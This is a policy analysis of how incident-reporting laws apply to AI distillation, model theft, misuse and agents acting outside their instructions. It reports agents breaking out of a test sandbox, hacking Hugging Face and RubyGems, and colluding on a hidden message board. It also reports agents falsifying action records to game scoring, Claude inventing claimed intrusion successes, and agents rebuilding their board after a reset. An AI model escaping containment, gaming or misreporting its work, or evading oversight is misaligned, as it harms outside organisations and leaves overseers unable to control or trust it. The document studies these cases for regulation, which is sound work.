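In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made similar accusations early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and the White House issued its own warning in April. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the House Foreign Affairs Committee also heard from companies that detected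 distillation on their platforms.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It named six Chinese companies and described campaigns going back to at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

None of the reporting duties clearly covers distillation. The service gave the copiers the kind of answers it gives any customer, and the agencies describe the campaigns as violations of the developers' terms of use. False accounts might count as unauthorised access under NIS2, but they don't seriously disrupt the service. A developer could claim that millions of answers together reveal a trade secret. However, EU law generally lets people learn from a product by studying and testing it, although the terms of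 use complicate this. The Code's definition of exfiltration requires access to the weights or associated assets in secure storage. But its list of serious cybersecurity breaches is not exhaustive, so a signatory could still choose to treat distillation as one.

It is also hard to say when distillation becomes an incident. Anthropic's figures average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic customer could reach in a few months. The developer can see the campaign only after connecting thousands of accounts, and by then it may have been running for a long time. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that developers may find direct attacks easy enough to stop, while copying through third parties is harder to deal with. The developer may not see that traffic at all.

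There is a decent case for some kind of report. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies deliberately spread their operations across several providers so that no single one would detect them. An authority that received reports from all the providers could combine them to identify these operations. Anthropic also argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities would spread without them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is plausible, since a competitor that wants a model's coding skills has no particular reason to copy its refusals.

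Distillation does not belong in the same category as weight theft, because it usually produces a weaker model and the developer can interrupt it. Developers also have good reasons to report distillation voluntarily, since the culprit is a competitor and publicity may persuade governments to act, whereas a company that reports stolen weights has to admit that its own security failed. It would probably be enough for developers to report periodically on the size of distillation campaigns and the abilities they targeted, and to give notice immediately if somebody was extracting knowledge about weapons.

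### Who needs the report quickly

After a breach of customer data, customers are among the first who need to know. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reports that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but that no public disclosure is mandatory for AI incidents. After a weight theft, however, customers could do little with the information. The people who can use it in the first few days are those who might catch the thief, those the thief might attack next, and those who would have to defend themselves against the stolen model.

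Police and intelligence agencies might identify the thief or find the copy before it spreads, but the existing rules do not send the report to them directly. A cloud provider reports to a CSIRT or a competent authority, which can help remove an intruder but may know little about the model's abilities. A signatory to the Code reports to the AI Office, which is better able to judge those abilities but is not a security service. Arnold and Llerena expect the US federal government to be the central actor on national security, because states often lack the resources and expertise. A report of a stolen model would therefore do little good if it stayed with a state agency.

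Other developers need to know about a theft because they keep similar files behind similar defences. The industry's voluntary agreement of March 2025 already lets six of them warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* explains that a warning can include who the attackers may be and the signs of an attack, and that recipients may use it only for safety and security. The forum says this sharing has already led to concrete improvements at its members, but it gives no examples. Developers outside the group receive no warnings through the forum.

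The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies will share less if what they tell each other can trigger a duty to report to the government. This is a real risk for suspicions and failed attacks. The argument is weaker when a theft is confirmed, because that is serious enough to report whether or not the company has told its competitors.

Finally, an authority may have to warn possible targets. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, operators of hospitals and power grids might want to install updates sooner and watch their networks more closely. They would need to know what the model can do, but not which developer lost it or how it was stolen.

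A detailed report could help the next thief by describing which defence failed, where the developer keeps its other models and what it has yet to fix. The thief might learn from even a short public statement that the developer has noticed the theft, or criminals might learn that a copy may be for sale. An authority that collected such reports from every frontier developer would become an attractive target, so keeping reports confidential matters more here than for an ordinary outage.

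The first notice can avoid most of this danger by leaving out the technical details. It could state roughly when the theft happened, what level of capability the model had, whether the intruder still had access and whom the authority should call. California's reporting form requires little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. Arnold and Llerena consider that far too little for understanding an incident, but it is about right for the first hours after a theft. Once the developer had repaired the failed defence, it could explain the failure over a secure channel or in person. But if other developers had the same weakness, they would need to know about it immediately, even at some risk of a leak.

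## Misuse of a model by its users

Cloud rules are a poor fit for misuse by customers, because they require providers to report what goes wrong with their own services. When a paying customer uses a model to write phishing emails, the service has worked as designed and nobody has broken into the developer's systems. The developer may have the best record of what the customer did, but it isn't the victim, as it would be if someone had stolen the model's weights.

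### Crimes on rented servers

Suppose a fraudster rents servers from a cloud provider to host copies of a bank's website, and hundreds of people type in their passwords and lose their savings. NIS2 does not require the provider to report this, because its own service kept all four security properties. The servers stayed online, nobody altered or read the provider's data without permission, and the visitors' mistake about who ran the website did not affect the authenticity of the provider's service.

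If the customer instead uses the servers to break into a hospital's systems, the break-in is an incident as NIS2 defines the term. But the provider still has nothing to report, because the attack did not harm its own services. If NIS2 covers the hospital, the hospital has to report the attack.

This division of work is reasonable for cloud companies, which often don't know what their customers run. A developer that hosts its own model usually knows much more about what its customers do, so the same exemption leaves out more information that would be useful.

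Under AI laws, whether misuse must be reported depends mainly on the harm it causes. A death in an attack that a chatbot helped to plan could be a serious incident under the EU's AI Act, while the American state laws would normally require a report only for a catastrophe. None of these laws clearly requires a report when a user has received useful help with a weapon but hasn't yet used the weapon.

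### What a developer can see

Before anyone reads a conversation, a developer can see how a customer pays, roughly where they connect from and how fast their requests arrive. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes thousands of requests at a rate of several operations per second, too fast for a person to have typed.

Automated systems also scan the conversations themselves, and staff review some of what they find. In a February 2026 letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that after the system detects an account, reviewers decide whether the user broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). Anthropic used a similar mix of automated safeguards and investigations to identify 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

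A user ban is an imperfect trigger for a report. It has a date and an inspector can check it, but companies ban people for breaking their terms of use, which prohibit much that is legal. Requiring a report for every ban might also make developers slower to ban anyone.

### What it cannot see

A developer often has to infer intent from a long pattern of use, because the same request can come from a criminal or from someone doing honest work. In the espionage campaign, the attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and real security testers send very similar requests. The attackers also divided the attack into small tasks that looked ordinary in isolation.

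The developer may not know what happened afterwards either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that attackers may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's 2025 report of the same name describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts, but would have had to look elsewhere for the videos and their audience.

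A developer's first sign of misuse sometimes comes from another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. In a scam like this, the developer might have the script, while the messaging service has a record of contact with the victim and a bank has a record of the payment.

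Even detailed logs can contain false claims about what an attack achieved. Anthropic found that Claude had overstated its successes during the espionage campaign and sometimes invented data, including claims to have obtained credentials that didn't work. A developer that counted every break-in Claude claimed would have reported too many.

A developer does not see misuse of its model when people run downloaded weights on their own computers. A duty to report misuse of hosted models could also push some criminals towards open-weight ones, though nobody knows how many would switch.

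### Espionage, stolen keys and a shooting

Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The model typically took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person took two to ten minutes to review its findings and approve the attack.

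Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified some of the affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. It published its account in November.

No law clearly required Anthropic to report the campaign. California's SB 53 was not yet in force, and the known harm was far below its threshold for a catastrophe. The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but stolen data does not fit easily into the four kinds of harm the Act lists. The Code of Practice, which Anthropic had signed, comes closest to requiring a report. It includes cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, and Claude's involvement led to the intrusions. A lawyer could still argue that the Code means only attacks on the developer's own systems.

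Some victims may have had to report the intrusions under NIS2 or data protection law, but each could have described only the attack on itself. Anthropic could see that about 30 targets belonged to one campaign, which is a good reason to want a report from the developer even when the victims also have to file one.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an actor that Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the actor's malware, then rebuilt it until it evaded them. The actor also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

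Again, no duty clearly applied to the developer. NIS2 would not have guaranteed reports from the victims either, even those in the EU, because it excludes public bodies that work in national security or defence, and several of the targets were such bodies.

The same Anthropic report describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who stole API keys during their break-ins. These keys let software use a model on a customer's account. The attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

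Misuse through a stolen key is the kind most like a cloud incident, because the attackers used somebody else's account without permission. If the developer counts as a cloud provider, the theft might meet the current test for malicious compromise of data related to the service, however few users it affects. But the test would not apply if the criminals had opened their own account for the same attacks, so it is the wrong test for misuse.

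In a Canadian case involving one person rather than an organised group, OpenAI's systems flagged a user's account in June 2025 for reasons including possible furthering of violence. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that in February 2026 police alleged the 18-year-old user had killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge.

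O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" when it banned the account. The company had since relaxed its criteria for contacting the police, which no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. OpenAI discovered that the user had opened a second account only after the suspect's name became public.

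Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report such threats, and The Next Web (2026) pointed out that OpenAI could reverse its voluntary changes at any time. The radio station 620 CKRM reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, had called for a national reporting threshold. Lawmakers with one terrible case in mind could easily set that threshold too low. They would need to know how many of the similar accounts OpenAI had flagged belonged to people who never hurt anyone, and OpenAI gave no figure in its letter.

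### Ten thousand flagged accounts

An invented example shows why this number matters. Suppose a developer has one billion users, and each month its systems flag one account per 100,000 for possible violence, or 10,000 accounts in total. Of these users, 100 are planning an attack, while the others are writing novels, joking or expressing anger that they will never act on. A stricter review identifies 300 cases as serious threats to life, including 70 of the 100 real plans.

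| Reporting rule | What the authority receives each month | Real plans it could investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Every flagged account | 10,000 individual reports | 100, or 1% of the reports |
| Totals only | One report with numbers by country and type of threat | None |
| Severe cases only | 300 individual reports | 70, or about 23% of the reports |

If each individual report takes half an hour to read, the first rule requires 5,000 hours of reading a month, or about 31 full-time staff, excluding any investigation. Requiring reports only of severe cases reduces this to 150 hours, which one person could manage. But that rule misses 30 real plans, and it relies on the developer to make the most difficult judgement. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the company's reviewers had already looked at the account and decided it did not meet their criteria.

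Aggregate reports can show whether a developer's judgement deserves a closer look. If two similar companies each flag 10,000 accounts, but one refers 300 to the police and the other refers three, an authority could ask the second to explain its criteria. It could also examine a sample of the cases that each company chose not to refer. Aggregate reports can't stop an attack, however, so they would work better alongside reports of severe cases than as a replacement for them.

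The result depends heavily on the share of accounts flagged. If the developer makes its system more cautious and flags one account per 10,000, the same user base produces 100,000 cases a month, perhaps with only a few more real plans. The Frontier Model Forum warns that overly broad definitions can bury the reports that authorities could act on. Its members benefit from narrow definitions because they would have to file the reports, but the arithmetic here supports the warning.

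Organised misuse is easier to handle, because an authority can count campaigns instead of accounts. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks that broke its rules, or about two a month, which is few enough for an authority to read a detailed report on each. A duty could require a report on every campaign by a state or organised criminals, even when nobody has died, and keep the threat-to-life test for people acting alone.

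### Duties to report suspected crimes

The EU already requires cloud providers to report some suspected crimes by their customers, but under the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online services, rather than NIS2. Under Article 18 of the Act, a hosting service, including a cloud provider, must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities if it learns of something that makes it suspect a crime threatening a person's life or safety. The duty applies whether the crime has already happened, is under way or is likely to happen.

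The fake bank website would not meet this test, since it threatened only people's savings. The hospital attack could, if it put patients at risk. The duty sets no minimum number of users or length of outage, so it fits misuse cases much better than the NIS2 thresholds do.

It is less certain that the duty covers every chatbot. Hosting means storing information provided by users at their request. A saved conversation fits fairly well, but an API request that the developer deletes after answering may not. The threshold also leaves room for judgement. "Suspicion" seems easier to meet than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI looked for in 2025, but a reviewer who reads an ambiguous conversation may honestly suspect nothing.

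Banks have a broader duty. They must monitor transactions and report those they suspect of involving criminal money, even when nobody's life is in danger. They are in a similar position to AI developers, because the payment system works normally when criminals use it and each bank sees only part of what the customer does.

Banking also provides evidence of over-reporting. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that European authorities investigated only about 10% of such reports further. The economist Előd Takáts argues in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007) that a bank will report too much if it faces a fine for missing a suspicious transaction but loses little by sending a useless report, and that the authority will then struggle to find the important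 cases.

Reports outside the 10% can still become useful when the same name appears in a later case. But an AI developer would have the same incentive to over-report as a bank, and conversations are often harder to interpret than payments. Fining developers for lacking a proper review process would probably cause less over-reporting than fining them for each dangerous user they fail to report.

Canada's government has proposed a lighter duty in Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026. Chatbot operators would have to describe how they decide to contact the police and publish how often they do so (McCarthy Tétrault, *Bill C-34*), but they would not have to report individual incidents (DLA Piper, *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*). A new regulator could also issue guidance on when to contact the police (GALA, *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms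 and AI chatbots*).

This is close to the totals-only rule in the example. It would not have produced a police report about the Tumbler Ridge account, but it might have exposed OpenAI's strict criteria to criticism months before the shooting. The bill is still under discussion. *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill* (Collins, 2026) reported on 2 December that Canada's privacy commissioner thought the bill could coexist with a separate Senate bill on pornography.

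### The privacy objection

A cloud outage can be reported without identifying any customer, but a misuse report may give the police the name and private conversations of someone who has committed no crime and may never learn of the report. People ask chatbots about illnesses, marriages and thoughts that they would not share with a friend. If they expect the company to pass on anything alarming, some will stop asking, including people the chatbot might have persuaded to get help.

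Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression, liberty and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages. A law that authorises a search must not intrude on privacy more than is reasonably necessary. In *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 259*, Geist (2026) discussed the surveillance risks of chatbot companies reporting users to the police. A reporting duty based on content could extend well beyond violence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that China requires AI companies to report any "illegal content" to the government, and Chinese law prohibits much political speech.

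Fines may make the problem worse. A Canadian civil liberties group republished an Epoch Times opinion piece arguing that Bill C-34's unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will encourage companies to monitor and disclose too much. The group campaigns on these issues, but the prediction matches the experience of banks.

Some developers already monitor conversations and decide whom to report, under rules they write themselves. A law could limit what they pass on, require a person to review each case and set a date by which the police must delete reports that lead nowhere. That is a reason to regulate companies that already monitor their users, but it does not justify making others start. A legal duty would also make it harder for a company to decide later to collect less.

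The Digital Services Act rules out any general obligation to monitor users. Under Article 18, a provider must report what it learns about crimes but doesn't have to search for them. A company can therefore reduce its duty by looking less carefully, and the most private services may send no reports at all. Lawmakers who want reliable reports have to require some monitoring, and should be open about its drawbacks.

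A middle course is for the chatbot itself to respond. Bill C-34 would require the service to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously harm someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service with a person available at that moment. This could help someone in distress without giving their name to the police, though it would do little to stop a person determined to hurt others.

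The objection is also much weaker against reports on organised campaigns. A report on the 2025 espionage operation could have listed the targets, the methods and the attackers' accounts without including anything from an ordinary user's conversations. If the attackers had used a stolen API key, the developer would have needed to separate their requests from the legitimate customer's before sending the logs to anyone.

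## Models that act outside their instructions

In 2026, agents from several developers entered other organisations' systems without any instruction to do so from a developer or a user. This differs from misuse, where a user wants the result. Cloud law is designed for incidents with an attacker and a victim, and it does not obviously cover a company whose own test attacks another organisation.

### The incidents of 2026

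The most serious known case is the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to Arnold and Llerena, its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* quotes Hugging Face's statement that the intruder reached a "limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, adds that no customer data was stolen.

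Two earlier episodes became widely known only in September. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They left about 18,000 messages, exchanging answers to test questions and tips for getting around their restrictions, according to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026).

In May, agents also reached RubyGems, a public library of code for the programming language Ruby. Researchers said that the agents flooded it with 2,000 packages and tried to steal API keys (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI told AFP that the agents had used the site only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information. *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that RubyGems suspended new registrations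 for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. Even if OpenAI is right about the tasks, the way its agents carried them out disrupted RubyGems.

Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) links this to the OpenAI case. An Anthropic test model also filed visa forms with the US State Department. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies in a cybersecurity test, apparently mistaking them for part of the exercise.

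### METR's investigation

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face breach. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on a shared message board, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible, and were looking for some way to get a passing score. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked, whereas early accounts, including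 Arnold and Llerena's, described the breach as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

The agents also extensively researched how to falsify the records of their actions, because they assumed the scoring system would read those records. METR found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

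The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a recurrence. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted in the report. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that worry about deterring other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting decisions. The main counts are probably about right, but one week of evidence isn't enough to determine how common such behaviour was at OpenAI.

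### What the hacked company has to report

Under cloud law, the breach would be an incident at Hugging Face. Hugging Face stores models and runs them for customers, so it could well be a cloud provider. If NIS2 covers it, the breach fits two of the current tests for a reportable incident. One covers unauthorised access that could severely disrupt operations, and the other covers malicious compromise of data related to the service.

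Both tests refer to malice, which is awkward when the intruder is an AI agent trying to pass an evaluation. This hardly matters on the first day, because a company that finds an intruder using its credentials will suspect an attack, and suspicion is enough. But if the developer had called first to explain what had happened, a lawyer could argue that the intrusion was an accident, reportable under the data test only if it affected enough users. It seems more sensible to judge the intrusion by what the intruder did. Lawmakers could do this by adding unauthorised access by an AI system to both tests.

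In *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), the law firm HSF Kramer considers the duty to report a personal data breach unchanged when there is no human attacker. The EU's data protection regulation covers accidental as well as unlawful access, so nobody has to work out what the agent was trying to do. However, the regulation applies only to personal data, and an agent that copies source code or model files may not touch any.

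Hugging Face alerted the authorities before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's. The other victims were less likely to send a report. The dormant wiki may have had no one looking after it, and NIS2 does not cover most organisations that small. A non-profit code library might also fall below the size threshold, even though much commercial software depends on it. If the model submitted the visa forms as any applicant would, it probably compromised none of NIS2's four security properties, and EU law does not require an American ministry to report.

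As with misuse, OpenAI had no duty under NIS2 to report harm to another company. It could have to report its agents' later compromise of its own infrastructure if it counts as a cloud provider and the compromise affected its services. But that report would describe the damage to OpenAI and would not need to mention Hugging Face.

Requiring more from Hugging Face would not make up for the developer's missing report, because Hugging Face had no access to the agents' transcripts.

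### The breach under California's law

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July. It covers unreleased models, so it could apply to a breach during an internal test. But nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three categories of critical safety incident. To qualify under the fourth category, on deception, the breach had to meet several conditions.

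| Condition | Evidence from the breach | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques | Some agents falsified records of their actions | Probably |
| It used them against the developer, to get around controls or monitoring | The agents were trying to fool the scoring system | Arguable |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The test measured hacking skill, not deception | Probably |
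| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents attacked a real company, but caused limited damage | Doubtful |

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before the public knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's findings a month later make deception easier to establish. However, the agents falsified records to get a better score, and a scoring system is not obviously part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". One could argue that it counts because developers use test scores to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a false score can weaken those safeguards. The agents were also trying to defeat a check that, as METR understood it, OpenAI had never implemented, but the law refers to using deceptive techniques and does not explicitly require them to work.

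The exception for evaluations can also be hard to apply. IAPP describes an earlier test in which Anthropic told a version of its Mythos model to escape from a closed environment. The model escaped, then went beyond the assignment by posting on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The evaluation was designed to elicit the escape but probably not the post, and a developer would have to separate the two before applying the law.

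Arnold and Llerena consider catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. Better hacking skills could make a model's actions more harmful, but so could most improvements in AI, and this breach fell far short of mass injury or destruction. The opposite view is also reasonable, because several hundred agents attacked a real company over several days without human direction. That is much closer to the disasters the law describes than a high test score is.

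GovAI notes that California officials considered the breach below the state's threshold. A court might disagree, but other developers are likely to rely on the officials' view. Under that view, the fourth category will cover few harmless events, because this breach was about as clear a warning as a state can expect before people get hurt.

### The breach under the AI Act

In the EU, the first difficulty is classifying the harm. The breach caused no deaths and did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. It might have violated obligations to protect rights if the agents reached personal data. Serious harm to property is probably the best fit, since Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems, but that depends on whether an intrusion into a server counts as harm to property.

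The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is more promising. The breach was a cyberattack involving OpenAI's models. The narrower reading, that only attacks on a developer's own systems count, would exclude attacks by a developer's model on somebody else, one of the main dangers the Code is meant to address.

One of the models was already on sale, which gives some support to Bastians and Herbosch's view that the breach was reportable. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product, available in Europe, whose provider has a duty to report serious incidents. The German broadcaster DW reported that GPT-5.6 had launched earlier in July. If the launch came before the attack on 11 July, at least some of the agents were running on a model that the Act already covered.

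By contrast, Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, that the breach likely falls outside the reporting duty because the model was unreleased and the evaluation internal. The duty, in Article 55(1)(c), applies to providers of models on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes testing before models reach the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

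Küsters is persuasive about the unreleased model but says little about Sol, the released one. Indirect causes count, so Sol did not have to be the main cause of the harm. The case for reporting therefore seems somewhat stronger, provided the harm was serious enough. But the best argument for a duty to report depends on a coincidence, because it would not apply if OpenAI had run the same test with only its unreleased model.

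### The exemption for testing before release

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. This is sensible, because a laboratory shouldn't have to comply with product rules for every experiment. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

A test in which an agent escapes and attacks a real company may not count as real-world testing under the Act, which defines the term as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check compliance. A company trying out a hiring tool on real applicants would fit this definition. OpenAI meant to run its test in a closed environment, and nobody planned to gather data from Hugging Face. On a literal reading, the definition excludes such an escape, even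 though the test is no longer contained.

MLex (2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute as saying that the Act could not create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. His reading fits the purpose of the exemption, as lawmakers could tolerate looser rules for laboratory work that mostly stays in the laboratory. A literal reading would also reward carelessness, because a company that tested an agent on outsiders by accident, through poor containment, would keep the exemption, while one that did so deliberately would lose it.

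The European Commission told MLex that it would assess each incident separately and that internal use of a model, including the kind of testing that OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing it on the market. The Act's preamble gives some support to this reading. It says that the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Testing a model that the company plans to sell could be essential to providing a product. But this reading would bring most commercial testing under the Act and leave Article 2(8) with little to exempt.

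Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need an update if the exemption covered models that break out on their own. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something goes on sale, and that these models affected other people before then.

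The Commission also told Soares's publication, Tech Policy Press, that providers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. This is easy to reconcile with Article 2(8) if the model eventually goes on sale, since its provider can be responsible for what happened during development, but harder if it never does. During an incident, a developer may not have decided whether to release the model, so it could not be sure whether it had to report.

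*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers contested the Act's reach. Stanciuc has since reported that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A finding about risk assessment would show that the Commission thinks the Act applies before release, but it would not settle whether developers must report such incidents.

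### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but did not file a formal report on RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 18 September). The AI Office knew about the RubyGems episode and was in contact with OpenAI.

The sources disagree about whether OpenAI filed an incident report on the wiki. On 7 September, The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that it had. *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), by the Spanish news agency EFE, also connected the report with the wiki, and Hennis's analysis of the filing starts from the same assumption. On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki.

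These accounts may all go back to one remark by the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, whom AFP quotes as saying, "We have indeed received an incident report." He was answering questions about the wiki, which favours The Next Web's version, but he did not say there which incident he meant, and OpenAI had already reported the Hugging Face breach. Euractiv's version should still be taken seriously, because it distinguished all three episodes. Until the Commission or OpenAI is more specific, it is certain only that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach.

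It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report either of the other two incidents. Soares says the Act required the RubyGems report, but Euractiv notes that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require one. A four-day stop on new registrations is hardly an irreversible disruption. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, observed that the Code sets no deadline for an event like the wiki takeover. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, which the wording easily allows.

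The two episodes were still worth reporting. In the wiki episode, OpenAI's agents used a shared channel that nobody had authorised, and in the RubyGems episode they disrupted an outside service. Both happened in the spring, before agents did the same things on a larger scale in July. An authority that knew about them could have asked what OpenAI was changing before the next large test, though this might not have prevented the breach.

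### When many agents cause one incident

Reporting laws tend to assume that one system causes an incident. The Hugging Face breach involved 700 agents, and it is hard to say what any one of them caused. If OpenAI had removed one agent, the others would almost certainly have carried on. Under the usual test, an agent is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, which gives the absurd result that no agent caused the breach.

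METR estimates that one agent, which acted as a coordinator, sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board during its active periods. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced to the coordinator. The sample is small, but the coordinator would not be the sole cause even if the share were much larger, because many agents had been pursuing the same projects before it began to organise them.

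OpenAI started all the agents, so it can treat them as one system and file one report. Reporting would be harder if the agents belonged to different companies. If 400 agents from one developer, 200 from a second and 100 from a third met on a public website and attacked a hospital together, the second and third developers could each say that the attack would have happened without their agents. This scenario is plausible because anybody's agents could have edited the wiki. A law could avoid the argument by requiring a report from every developer whose agents *took part*, and leaving the authority to combine the reports.

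California's deception category has a similar weakness, because it refers to what "a frontier model" does. In a large group of agents, one might falsify records while another attacks an outside company. The state can reasonably add their actions together if both run on the same model, but if they run on different models, a developer could argue that neither model met all the conditions.

It can also be hard to tell when such an incident is over. Küsters, drawing on a presentation by two OpenAI employees, writes that the company found the agents' message board, reset it and fixed the weaknesses behind it. A model that was still running rebuilt the same structure within two days. After the reset, the company might have reported in good faith that the incident was over. The cloud regulation's rule on recurring incidents would help only partly, because it requires a shared root cause and a large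 financial loss. For agents, the return of the same behaviour by a different route may be more informative than either criterion.

A report on an incident like this should therefore include details that a cloud report doesn't, such as how many agents took part, which models they ran on, how they communicated and whether all of them have stopped. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists collusion between copies of a model among the things METR wants investigators to examine. The developer can count its agents fairly quickly, but finding out whether they colluded may take weeks, so that finding belongs in a later report.

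### Covering training, evaluation and internal use

GovAI's proposal to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use matters because the most capable models are often available only inside the company, sometimes for months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Arnold and Llerena add that companies may run such models with fewer safeguards, especially when testing the limits of what a model can do, and that the gap between internal and public models may grow.

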